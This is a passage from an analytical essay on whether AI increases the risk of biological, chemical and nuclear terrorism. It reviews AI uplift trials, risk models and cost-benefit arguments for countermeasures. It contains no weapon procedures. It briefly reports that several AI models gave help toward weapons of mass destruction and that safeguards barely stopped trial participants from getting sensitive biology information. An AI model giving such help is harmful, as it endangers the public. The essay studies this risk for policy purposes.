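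The difference in materials weakens premise 4 but doesn't refute it. One reason the nuclear forecasts failed doesn't carry over to biology, but at least two others do, namely that few people try to acquire mass-casualty weapons and few are able to.

### Chemical weapons in between

Like uranium, chemicals don't multiply, so an attacker has to start with enough to do the damage he intends. The larger the attack, the more he must buy or make, store and move without anyone noticing. The plotters in Jordan in 2004 had gathered 20 tons of industrial toxins. Chemicals also don't spread from one victim to the next as a contagious disease does, so the quantity limits the number of deaths.

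Unlike uranium, though, many toxic chemicals are ordinary products. Industry makes chlorine in huge quantities, and cities use it to clean their water, so no government could restrict it as tightly as plutonium. The ingredients of nerve agents are easier to control because fewer people need them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, states must declare their chemical weapons and inspectors check the declarations, but even this is difficult. Inspectors set up a team to resolve gaps and inconsistencies in Syria's declaration, according to a glossary from DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry.

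Chemical weapons therefore have something like a chokepoint for the deadliest agents and almost none for the crude ones. AI could help an attacker most with the agents in between, where the ingredients are available but making the weapon takes skill. It can help much less with moving tons of material without the police noticing.

### Nuclear, chemical and biological claims

The record of failed forecasts applies almost unchanged to claims that AI will help terrorists explode a nuclear bomb, because they would still need to get fissile material. In Bunn's model, a group that has a weapon or the material for one has a 28 percent chance of exploding it. Even if AI raised that chance to 100 percent, the risk of nuclear terrorism would be less than four times as high. AI could add more risk by helping thieves plan a break-in or find a corrupt guard, so anyone who claims a larger increase should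 explain how AI would help terrorists get the material. The loss of oversight in Iran, which is unrelated to AI, is a better reason for concern about nuclear terrorism than the technical help a chatbot could give.

We should doubt claims about chemical attacks mainly for the number of deaths they predict. Terrorists have used chemical weapons many times, and the record shows that such attacks usually kill few people, so we don't need to rely on the error rate of nuclear forecasts. A forecast that AI will lead to more chemical attacks fits that record, but a forecast of deaths on the scale of an epidemic doesn't unless it explains where the attackers would get enough of the chemical and how they would spread it.

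How much the failed nuclear forecasts should lower confidence in a forecast of biological attack depends on what the forecaster assumes. A forecaster who expects many would-be mass murderers is open to the same criticism as the nuclear experts, because easy access to pathogens doesn't give anyone a motive to use them. Another might expect very few attackers but argue that AI will give them the skill that Aum Shinrikyo lacked. The nuclear record is little help in judging that forecast, because a shortage of fissile material could have stopped even skilled nuclear plotters.

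## Which obstacles AI lowers, and what the trials found

Whether premise 4 of the discount argument holds depends partly on how much AI helps at each step between wanting to kill many people and doing it. Researchers have begun to measure this for some steps. Novices now do much better on written tasks with AI than without it, but in the only large laboratory trial so far, they did about the same with AI as without it.

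### An attack as a chain of steps

Someone who wants to kill on a large scale has to decide on a biological or similar weapon, organise the work, learn what to do, get the materials, carry out the practical work, deliver the weapon, and avoid detection throughout. Failure at any step ends the attempt. The chance of success is therefore the product of the chances of passing each step, given success at the earlier ones. The numbers below are invented.

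| Step | Chance of getting past it |
|---|---|
| Intent | 10% |
| Organisation | 50% |
| Knowledge | 80% |
| Materials | 50% |
| Practical skill | 10% |
| Delivery | 10% |
| Avoiding detection | 50% |
| **Whole attack** | **0.01%, or 1 in 10,000** |

If AI doubles the chance of completing the practical step, from 10 to 20 percent, the chance of the whole attack succeeding also doubles, to 1 in 5,000. In practice it would probably rise by less. The people who need AI's help to get past that step are likely to be less capable than those who could have managed alone, so a larger share of them will fail at later steps.

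In this example, even a perfect teacher could raise the chance that an attacker knows enough only from 80 to 100 percent, which makes the whole attack a quarter more likely. A model could score very well on a test of knowledge and still add little risk if most attackers already knew enough.

The effects of help at several steps multiply. If AI raises the chance of success by half at each of four steps (organisation, materials, practical skill and delivery), the attack becomes about five times as likely (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5), even though the help at each step is modest. Studies that test a single step and find a modest effect can therefore understate the overall increase in risk.

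The table also treats each step as a single try, but someone whose experiment fails can often repeat it. If each try has an independent 10 percent chance of success, ten tries have a 65 percent chance of at least one success. But someone who doesn't know what went wrong will probably repeat the mistake, so their tries are not independent. Good advice on failures could therefore help more than good instructions.

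Forecasters seem to reason roughly this way. Those whom Parry and colleagues surveyed associated a fivefold uplift in the laboratory with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### Which steps AI could affect

The scarcity of fissile material limits anyone trying to build a nuclear bomb, however good their advice on the other steps. Knowledge and skill are more plausible bottlenecks for biological weapons, and a chatbot might be able to supply both.

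*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have concentrated too much on access to information, which is only an early part of the chain of steps to an attack. An attacker also needs equipment, materials and a deep understanding of laboratory work. The paper cites estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access. Its authors include Sayash Kapoor, who later signed the June 2026 letter on DNA screening, and employees of Cohere and Mistral, two AI companies with a commercial interest in lighter regulation. Their advice to study the whole chain is sound regardless, though such a study might weaken the paper's argument by finding that AI helps a little at many steps.

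AI can also help experts design viruses. Peter Bergen reports in the CTC Sentinel that scientists at Stanford University announced in August 2026 that they had used an AI program to design 16 new viruses and had then made them. The viruses infect bacteria and don't cause disease in people. The scientists already had the training and the laboratory to turn a design into a virus, so their success doesn't show that a novice could make a virus from such a design.

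Several plots failed at the later steps. Bergen describes three militants who tried to produce the poison ricin or had the means to: one in Britain in 2003, one in Cologne in 2018 and a doctor in Gujarat in 2025. Ricin comes from a common plant, so getting the material was not their main problem. The authorities arrested them before they could try to deliver the poison, and more laboratory advice would not have prevented the arrests.

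AI might even make detection easier in some cases. Unlike reading a textbook, asking a commercial chatbot about a weapon leaves a record with a company that may be looking for such questions. That advantage disappears if someone runs an open model on their own computer.

### Uplift on paper

Early studies of uplift asked people to write plans or answer questions, which is cheaper and safer than letting them do the work. The first, published in 2023, had no control group. RAND and OpenAI then ran trials comparing participants who had only the internet with participants who also had a language model, and neither found a statistically significant difference. Peppin and colleagues concluded from these and similar results that the language models of the time did not pose an immediate risk.

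That conclusion soon became dated. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with mid-2025 models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

| Trial | Participants | Written work | AI compared with internet only |
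|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 45 people with varied expertise | Plans for an attack | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students | Questions about making a biological threat | No significant difference |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Biology questions and coding tasks | 4.16 times as accurate |

The participants, tasks and scoring differed, so the table doesn't prove that better models caused the change. Better models are still the most natural explanation, because GPT-4, which OpenAI tested, was much weaker than the models that Zhang's novices used.

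On four tests, Zhang and colleagues could compare novices who had AI with experts who had only the internet, and the novices did better on three. This comparison somewhat favors the novices, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Both groups' scores could also be quite low. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that experts averaged 22 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test and novices with AI got 28 percent.

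In the same article, the latest models scored 55 to 61 percent without human help. Zhang and colleagues also found that models alone often did better than novices who used them. The novices must have ignored correct answers or asked their questions badly. Some of the gap should close as people learn to use AI, or as the models become better at dealing with confused users.

The trial has some weaknesses, but they are unlikely to explain a fourfold difference. Only ten of the 57 people worked on the shorter written tests, and everyone knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. A few participants found test questions posted online, and the researchers ended data collection early on one of the tests. Almost 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, so in mid-2025 those safeguards were not much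 of an obstacle for this kind of question.

Trained people may benefit too. In tests that Anthropic published in 2026 with its model Mythos Preview, PhD-level biologists wrote much better plans for a difficult virology task with AI than with the internet alone, scoring 0.64 instead of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even the best plans contained flaws. But in a smaller trial by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, trained biologists who used AI did slightly worse than those who didn't at predicting the dangers of an unfamiliar kind of organism, partly because invented facts in the models' answers misled them.

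### Eight weeks in a laboratory

A written plan can't show whether its author could carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested practical performance in 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The study randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The AI group had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

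Between June and August 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that doctors use in gene therapy. The researchers gave them a fully equipped laboratory and told them what to achieve, but not how or with which materials. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). Most experts and forecasters had expected AI to help considerably.

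With so few successes, chance could hide a fairly large effect. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that their trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73 percent chance if AI had tripled them. They had planned the trial assuming that about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group would finish.

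The researchers also combined the results for all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no effect and some harm, but the estimated probability that AI helps was 85.5 percent. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had announced in advance.

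The same model estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing all three core tasks by only 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Cubing 1.42 to get a near tripling is not valid, because AI did not help equally with each task. In the AI group 69 percent managed to grow the cells, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, but the AI group did slightly worse at assembling the DNA. The overall chance also depends on how often the same people succeed at several tasks.

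The AI group got further even when its members didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group completed 21 of them at a higher rate. It also successfully grew cells about six days sooner. These differences might have led to more completed projects if the trial had lasted longer. The 39 four-hour sessions totaled 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work, while a determined attacker could spend a year.

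The trial was also easier than an attack because participants didn't have to find a laboratory, buy materials, hide their work, or combine the tasks into one project. So the 6.6 percent who finished with only the internet were not close to being able to make a dangerous virus on their own. It is harder to say whether the trial overstated or understated the *difference* AI makes, since AI might also help with finding materials or planning a project.

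Other laboratory trials have been much smaller. One at Los Alamos National Laboratory in 2025 found no significant difference, but it had only ten participants, so it could have detected only a very large effect.

### Bad advice or clumsy hands

The result seemed to confirm that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, presumably because movements are easier to learn from video than from text. Over the eight weeks, the AI group lost confidence in AI's usefulness, while the internet group became more confident that AI would have helped them.

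But Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times that the models would also often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Novices are less able to notice such errors than experts, who may recognise a wrong answer and ask again. This may be why AI helps trained scientists more than results with novices suggest.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, of SecureBio and RAND, tried to separate the two explanations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by reading the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. Before doing any work by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method, a step that requires only information and reasoning.

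The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having made the right choice. Only 12 of them succeeded, so the main obstacle appeared to be the manual work. But many had requested several pieces, including wrong ones, and had used the wrong ones in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 of the 60 used the right pieces and the right method in their final attempt. The success rate for the manual work was therefore up to 41 percent (12 of 29) rather than 21 percent (12 of 56).

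If all 60 had received good advice and succeeded at the same 41 percent rate, about 25 would have completed the DNA task, twice the 12 who did. Four of those 12 went on to complete all the core tasks. If a third of the 25 had done the same, the AI group would have had about eight completions, or 10 percent, compared with 6.6 percent for the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in their lab work. It suggests that bad advice explains much of the failure, but that better advice on this one choice would not have enabled most novices to complete the core tasks.

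### How long it takes to learn

Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They and their colleagues at SecureBio estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision or weeks without it. They estimate that learning to follow a long procedure and recognise common mistakes takes weeks to months, learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and learning to work out the cause of an unfamiliar failure takes years.

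They say the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills, so society shouldn't rely on would-be attackers' inexperience for its safety. They point out that American universities award more than 130,000 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences a year, and 7,500 students, some still at school, compete every year to engineer organisms. Brent and McKelvey argue similarly, citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself the chemistry to build a large bomb.

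The trial supports part of this. More than half of the internet group grew human cells without a mentor, although this was supposed to require tacit knowledge that students get from one. But only one in fifteen people in that group completed all the tasks. The student competitors usually have teachers and well-run laboratories. Explosives are also a weak analogy because chemicals, unlike cells, can't be killed by careless handling.

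According to the Hindustan Times article, diagnosing and fixing a failed experiment is an essential skill that nobody can learn from a textbook alone. It is at the difficult end of Jia and colleagues' scale. The Virology Capabilities Test tries to measure this skill, and models now do well on the test. If their advice on real failures is as good as their scores, AI may replace the tacit knowledge that takes longest to acquire before it replaces the simplest. A novice would still have to learn to use a pipette, but that takes weeks rather than years.

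### Do terrorists want this help?

All these trials recruited cooperative people who wanted to learn or were paid to try, whereas terrorists have to choose the project themselves. Antonia Juelich's interviews with former members of Boko Haram, which Bergen cites, are good evidence that terrorists adopt AI and teach one another to use it. But all 27 interviewees had left the same group, and they described the weapons the group already preferred.

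Bergen also cites a test, published in July 2026, in which the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 AI models about weapons of mass destruction. Fifteen gave information beyond what was publicly available, and a third gave "real assistance" with making such a weapon or planning an attack.

This is worrying because an attacker needs only one helpful model. But the testers measured the models' answers, not what anyone could do with them. The laboratory trial showed that these can differ greatly, since its participants used models without safety filters and often received confident, detailed advice that was wrong. A terrorism specialist who asks well-chosen questions may also get more useful answers from a model than a real terrorist would.

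Bergen cites research by Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog on 335 terrorists with a wide range of beliefs. Among those who had been to university, engineering was by far the most popular subject. Engineers could probably follow technical instructions, but few would have spent much time in a biology laboratory. AI might help them more than it helps biologists, who need less help, or people with no technical education, who would find it harder to use.

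### Righetti's lone attackers

Luca Righetti's model for GovAI is the most careful public attempt to link uplift to the number of people who might use it. It covers one scenario, in which a person or a very small group makes a virus to start an epidemic. Righetti names three barriers that currently make this unlikely. The attacker has to know of a suitable virus, have the skill to make it, and plan the operation without being stopped.

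He then sets a threshold for when AI would weaken each barrier. For laboratory skill, a randomised trial would have to show that AI enabled an additional 10 percent of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make influenza. For planning, a panel of experts would have to judge plans made with AI satisfactory. The earlier estimate, that the risk of an epidemic would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent a year, assumes that AI crosses both thresholds. If AI could also identify new viruses suitable for an epidemic, Righetti's central estimate of the average death toll would rise from 14,000 a year to 50,000, with a range from 3,000 to almost a million.

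The table uses his central inputs to show which groups would account for the added risk. It multiplies the number of people in each group by the share who could make the virus and by the share who would try in a given year. It leaves out the chance of getting caught. The inputs are rounded, so the results don't exactly match those of his full simulation.

| Group | Able to make the virus, without AI | With AI coaching | Able and willing, per year, without AI | With AI coaching |
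|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology | 30,000 | 60,000 | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| 20 million with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering | 200,000 | 2.2 million | 0.006 | 0.132 |
| 200 million others | 200,000 | 2 million | 0.002 | 0.040 |

With AI, the biologists' share of the capable people who would try falls from about half to less than a tenth. Most of the danger then comes from people with a general scientific education, like Gambetta and Hertog's engineers. Righetti thinks a given biologist is five times as likely to try as a given person in this second group, but the second group is so much larger that it outweighs the difference.

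The willingness figures are tiny and rest on very little evidence. His assumption that AI makes people without doctorates twice as likely to try is reasonable, because more people attempt what looks feasible, but it is untested. If AI left willingness unchanged, the figures for the second and third groups would halve. But he also assumes that AI doesn't change the share of attackers who get caught, so if AI helped them hide, he would be underestimating the risk.

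Righetti also helped run the laboratory trial, so we can compare its result with his threshold. People with AI were 1.4 percentage points less likely to complete the core tasks than people without it. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 points worse to 7 points better, which excludes an improvement of 10 points. The tasks were also easier than making influenza from scratch. Mid-2025 models therefore almost certainly fell short of his threshold for laboratory skill.

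In his model, if AI made success in the laboratory 1.32 times as likely, the trial's smaller estimate of uplift, and changed nothing else, the risk of an epidemic would rise from 0.15 to about 0.20 percent a year. At 2.35, the top of the interval, it would rise to 0.35 percent. Someone who had inferred a sevenfold increase from the AI models' test scores should have lowered that estimate considerably after reading the trial.

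In a 2026 post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Righetti wrote that the result had led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. He also warned that the trial covered only one kind of threat and might underestimate what AI can do in the real world, because many participants may have been slow to learn how to use it. For example, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment could help users get a diagnosis from a model. But Hong and colleagues found no sign that people who used AI more heavily, or uploaded more images, had more success growing cells.

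### How long the result will last

Null results in this field go out of date quickly. Four new frontier models came out while the participants were in the laboratory, and by the time Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, the models they had tested were no longer the best available. Righetti wants a new trial about every six months. The first trial cost 1.9 million dollars, a small sum for an AI company, but it took more than a year for a team of four. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published.

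Two findings suggest that newer models will have a larger effect. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and give better answers to badly written questions. Such an increase has already occurred in the trials on paper, where RAND and OpenAI found no significant effect with models from 2023 and 2024, but models from 2025 produced a fourfold improvement.

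Sceptics can answer that higher test scores might again overstate the practical effect. Participants in Hong's trial could use OpenAI's o3, which had already outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but the practical effect fell far short of those scores. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of how well models plan work with DNA, relies on a simulator and cautions that it doesn't directly measure whether models improve results in a real laboratory. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on the messy data of ordinary experiments. These tasks are closer to what a struggling novice would show a chatbot, but the model still only has to interpret the data.

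The evidence on why participants failed helps explain how both sides can be partly right. Better models can correct wrong advice, which seems to have caused a large share of the failures in the DNA task. They can't give someone steady hands or more time, though they can help people waste less of it. A repeat of the trial with 2026 models would therefore probably find more uplift than the first one. I expect AI would come closer to doubling the completion rate than to matching the fourfold gain on paper, and most novices would still be unable to finish. But this estimate rests on one reanalysis of a single task.

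Premise 4 is therefore stronger for novices than for people with some training. Novices faced several obstacles at once, and removing one left the others in place, just as a terrorist who gets advice on bomb design still lacks uranium. A trained biologist already has the manual skills and can recognise a bad answer, and so may need help with only one or two steps. Nobody has yet published a controlled trial of how much AI helps trained biologists in the laboratory, and Righetti thinks trials with teams of experts will be much harder to run than the one with novices.

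## How large a discount the nuclear record supports

Bayes' theorem gives a way to work out how far the failed nuclear forecasts should lower an estimate of the risk of AI-enabled attack. The simplest version compares the hypothesis that experts on such threats are about right with the hypothesis that they overstate the risk tenfold. Someone with no opinion starts by giving each a 50 percent probability.

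The experts whom Lugar surveyed gave a mean probability of 29.2 percent for a nuclear attack within ten years. If they were about right, the chance of a decade without one was 0.708. If they overstated the risk tenfold, the true figure was 2.92 percent and the chance of no attack was 0.971. No attack came, so the probability that they overstated the risk becomes

0.5 × 0.971 / (0.5 × 0.971 + 0.5 × 0.708) = 0.58.

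A decade without an attack therefore raises the probability that the forecasts overstated the risk tenfold, but only from 50 to 58 percent, because a decade without an attack was likely either way.

Suppose that biosecurity experts share whatever tendency the nuclear experts had. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 1.5 percent a year if AI matched top virologists. The true risk is then either 1.5 percent or 0.15 percent. Before we look at the nuclear record, we give the two equal weight, and the expected risk is 0.83 percent. Afterwards we give the higher figure a weight of 0.42 and the lower one 0.58, and the expected risk is 0.72 percent.

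This looks like a large discount, since the estimate has fallen by half. But most of the fall came before the nuclear record entered the calculation. Of the 0.78 percentage points, about 0.67 came from assuming that experts were as likely as not to overstate tenfold, and only 0.11 came from the decade without an attack. Other starting assumptions give very different answers:

| Starting belief in tenfold overstatement | Estimate before the record | After one decade without an attack | After two |
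|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.37% | 1.32% | 1.27% |
| 50% | 0.83% | 0.72% | 0.62% |
| 90% | 0.29% | 0.25% | 0.23% |

The starting belief changes the estimate by a factor of about five, while two decades without an attack lower it by a quarter at most. A sceptic and a worrier should therefore disagree about as much after hearing about the nuclear forecasts as they did before.

The estimate also depends on which hypotheses we include. If we add a third, that the true risk is twice what experts say, and give all three equal weight, the estimate is 1.55 percent before the record and 1.17 percent after one decade. The record can't show whether experts overstate the risk tenfold or a hundredfold, because a decade without an attack is almost equally likely in either case (97.1 percent and 99.7 percent, respectively).

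### Stronger and weaker versions

The experts Lugar surveyed made no forecast for the decade after 2015. If they had repeated their 29.2 percent, two decades without an attack would raise the probability that the forecasts were ten times too high to 65 percent. Allison gave 51 percent for each of the two decades, and his record would raise that probability to 79 percent and lower the estimate for an epidemic to 0.43 percent. But he was one of the more alarmed forecasters. With the Lugar median of 20 percent, one decade without an attack raises the probability only to 55 percent.

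These figures assume that nuclear and biosecurity experts make the same errors, which is doubtful. Suppose there is only a 50 percent chance that they do, and that otherwise the nuclear record is no guide to biosecurity experts. After two decades, the probability that biosecurity experts overstate the risk tenfold is then the average of 65 and 50 percent, or about 58 percent. That is roughly the figure after one decade if both groups are assumed to make the same errors.

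The absence of plots that came close is stronger evidence that the forecasts were too high. In Matthew Bunn's nuclear model, terrorists get a weapon or the material for one between three and four times for every explosion. If half of the cases that didn't end in an explosion stayed secret, the chance of two decades with no explosion and no known failure is about 21 percent if the Lugar survey's mean forecast was right, and 87 percent if it was ten times too high. That raises the probability that the forecast was ten times too high from 50 to 81 percent.

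| Evidence | Belief in tenfold overstatement | Estimate, starting from 1.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.83% |
| One decade without an attack | 58% | 0.72% |
| Two decades | 65% | 0.62% |
| Two decades, 50% chance that the error carries over | 58% | 0.72% |
| Two decades and no known near-success | 81% | 0.41% |
| Same, 50% chance that the error carries over | 65% | 0.62% |

Even the strongest version only halves the reader's initial estimate, from 0.83 to 0.41 percent. That version is probably too strong, because guards and locks may explain why nobody got nuclear material, and biology has no chokepoint as tight as uranium. Anyone who draws a full tenfold discount from the nuclear record must have accepted most of that discount before considering the record.

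### What the calculation leaves out

Some estimates are already low because the forecaster knows this history. Luca Righetti knew it when he wrote his report for GovAI, so we should start with a less than 50 percent chance that he overstates the risk tenfold. The first row of the earlier table might suit him better, and in that row the nuclear record hardly changes anything.

The same experts also make different errors on different subjects, so one correction factor can't be right for all their forecasts. The biosecurity experts who may have overestimated the number of attackers clearly underestimated how soon AI would match top virologists. That underestimate was about when the condition for the 1.5 percent would be met, so it doesn't show that the 1.5 percent is too low.

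The hardest problem is that technology changes the risk. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, quote the historian Walter Laqueur, who wrote soon after the Tokyo subway attack that some terrorists would "almost certainly" use weapons of mass destruction in the foreseeable future. They count this as another failed prediction, though the chlorine bombs in Iraq might qualify as such weapons. They ask anyone who expects a break with the past to explain why terrorists "will suddenly get their act together".

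That is a fair demand, and whether AI meets it depends on why the old forecasts were too high. In Righetti's model, AI coaching multiplies by eleven the number of people able to make a dangerous virus. If earlier experts overstated the danger tenfold because they overestimated how many people were capable of an attack, an increase of that size would cancel their error. If they instead overestimated how many people wanted to commit mass murder, most of the error would remain.

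### Allison's argument from consequences

Allison thinks this arithmetic matters little. He wrote that the central point was not whether the odds were 51 or 15 percent, because the size of a threat is its likelihood times its consequences, and a nuclear explosion would be devastating. Since preventive measures cost little, he argued, governments should proceed with them.

He had put the point more strongly in *A Response to the Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics*, which says that Cold War policymakers thought a nuclear war unlikely but concluded that they must do everything feasible to prevent one. The 2018 version makes a different argument, because it recommends only measures of modest cost, and many feasible measures are ruinously expensive. By his own formula, cutting the likelihood from 51 to 15 percent cuts the threat by 70 percent.

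John Mueller and Mark Stewart, an Australian engineer, show how much this can matter. They calculate the benefit of a security measure as

benefit = probability of a successful attack × losses × reduction in risk.

By 2009, American governments were spending about 75 billion dollars a year more on domestic security and intelligence than before the 11 September attacks. Mueller and Stewart assume, generously in their view, that the extra money removed 45 percent of the risk. For the worst case, a nuclear explosion at Grand Central Terminal in New York, they put the losses at up to 5 trillion dollars. The spending then breaks even if

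*p* = 75 / (5,000 × 0.45) = 3.3 percent a year,

or about one such attack every thirty years. For bombings that each did 100 million dollars of damage, it would have to prevent 1,667 a year.

Odds of 51 percent over a decade come to 6.9 percent a year, which makes the extra spending worth about 155 billion dollars a year, twice what it cost. Odds of 15 percent a decade come to 1.6 percent a year and a benefit of about 36 billion, less than half the cost. So the difference that Allison waved away decides whether this spending was worthwhile. (Both figures flatter the spending, since his odds covered the whole world and not just American cities.)

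Allison could reply that he never asked for $75 billion of general security. Mueller and Stewart themselves write that someone who finds the nuclear scenario dangerously likely should spend money on reducing the risk of nuclear terrorism, not on protecting everything. Allison's main recommendation was to lock up uranium, so they disagree on this less than their tone suggests.

### Why vast consequences can't settle the matter

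If terrible consequences made probability irrelevant, they would justify almost any response. Vice President Cheney came close to this position in what became known as the One Percent Doctrine, which treats even a small chance of catastrophe as a certainty when deciding how to respond. This deliberately overstates a 1 percent risk a hundredfold. The London Review of Books' review of *Worst-Case Scenarios*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, points out that the doctrine would justify torturing a man on the slim chance that he knew where a bomb was.

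It also contradicts itself. In a passage that the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces, Sunstein imagines a rule against any action with a 1 percent chance of causing significant harm. So many actions would break the rule that the likely result is paralysis, and doing nothing might break it too.

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein argues that governments should take precautions against worst cases, partly because people sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a true catastrophe is. Politicians also have a motive to delay precautions whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later. But he warns in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* that eliminating the worst case sometimes causes far more serious problems than it solves. In *Laws of Fear* he proposes a narrow principle for the most serious risks, combined with close attention to costs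 and benefits. The Volokh reviewer complains that some of Sunstein's alternatives seem ad hoc, and a "narrow" principle does leave a lot to the judgment of whoever applies it.

An article from the Cato Institute concedes that the cost-benefit approach relies on information nobody has about the likelihood and size of the harm. Mueller and Stewart's break-even calculation partly avoids this problem by working out how likely an attack would have to be for a measure to justify its cost. People who can't agree whether the risk is 1.5 or 0.15 percent may still agree that it is above 0.04 percent.

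### Which measures survive a tenfold discount

The same method works for epidemics. If one kills 100,000 people, the minimum in the Forecasting Research Institute's question, a risk of 1.5 percent a year means 1,500 expected deaths a year, and a risk of 0.15 percent means 150. Comparing deaths with costs requires a value for a life saved. GovAI's report treats 12,000 expected deaths as equivalent to about 100 billion dollars, or roughly 8.3 million dollars per death.

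In the table below, the costs and effects of the first two measures are invented for illustration. The third has the cost and effect that Mueller and Stewart assumed for the increase in security spending after 2001.

| Measure | Cost per year | Share of risk removed | Lives saved per year at 1.5% | At 0.15% | Pays if the annual risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | $100 million | 30% | 450 | 45 | 0.04% |
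| AI restrictions that also hinder many honest biologists | $1 billion | 30% | 450 | 45 | 0.4% |
| Security programme on the post-2001 scale | $75 billion | 45% | 675 | 68 | 20% |

With these numbers, screening is worth its cost even after a tenfold discount, while the security programme isn't worth its cost with no discount at all. The size of the discount matters only for the middle measure, which is worth its cost at 1.5 percent but not at 0.15 percent. It is still worth its cost at 0.72 percent, and only just at 0.41 percent, the lowest estimate in the earlier table of evidence. Rejecting it would therefore take a larger discount than the nuclear record supports.

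The assumed death toll matters more than a tenfold discount. If an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, which is Righetti's central estimate, each break-even risk is 25 times lower. The AI restrictions are then easily worth their cost after the discount. Even the 75-billion-dollar programme is worth its cost if the annual risk is above 0.8 percent, so it would be justified at 1.5 percent but not quite at 0.72 percent.

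Stern and Wiener (2006), in *Precaution Against Terrorism*, suggest that a government might also add a "catastrophe premium", because people seem more upset by thousands of deaths in one disaster than by the same number spread over many accidents. A premium that counted each death in an epidemic as ten would exactly cancel a tenfold discount. Whether to add one is a moral question, and the accuracy of old forecasts has no bearing on it.

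Safety measures can also cause deaths. Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate that airport security delays caused 500 or more extra road deaths a year because people drove instead of flying. Restrictions on AI in biology could do similar harm by slowing medical research. At a risk of 0.15 percent a year, restrictions that save 45 lives do more harm than good if the treatments they delay would have saved more than 45.

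Righetti advises "action, but not overreaction". He prefers specific safeguards, such as filtering a model's answers and removing dangerous material from its training data, which he compares to requiring seat belts instead of banning cars. He also notes that governments must weigh even tens of thousands of expected deaths a year against natural pandemics and other causes of death.

### Iraq and the quiet years before 2001

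The invasion of Iraq in 2003 is the clearest example of a costly response to an overstated threat. Jessica Stern and Jonathan Wiener describe it as an application of the precautionary principle, the rule in environmental policy that uncertainty does not justify inaction against a grave danger. President Bush argued that America could not wait for "the final proof". His administration also put the burden on Saddam Hussein to prove that he had no weapons of mass destruction. After the invasion, the American team that searched for them concluded that Iraq had essentially destroyed its arsenal soon after the 1991 Gulf War.

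The failed forecasts of nuclear terrorism did not cause the Iraq war, which began before Allison's book or Lugar's survey appeared. The mistake also concerned Iraq's arsenal, not the odds of an attack within a decade. But the reasoning was the same as Allison's when he called the exact odds beside the point. Because the consequences would be so terrible, weak evidence seemed good enough.

Stern and Wiener illustrate how such reasoning can look sound. A 1 percent chance a year of an attack that would kill 500,000 people means an expected 5,000 deaths a year, so a war that ended this risk might seem worth fighting. But the Iraq war killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members, according to Bergen. Even if it had removed the whole risk, it would have taken about 40 years to save as many people as it killed, or about 400 years if the risk was a tenth as large.

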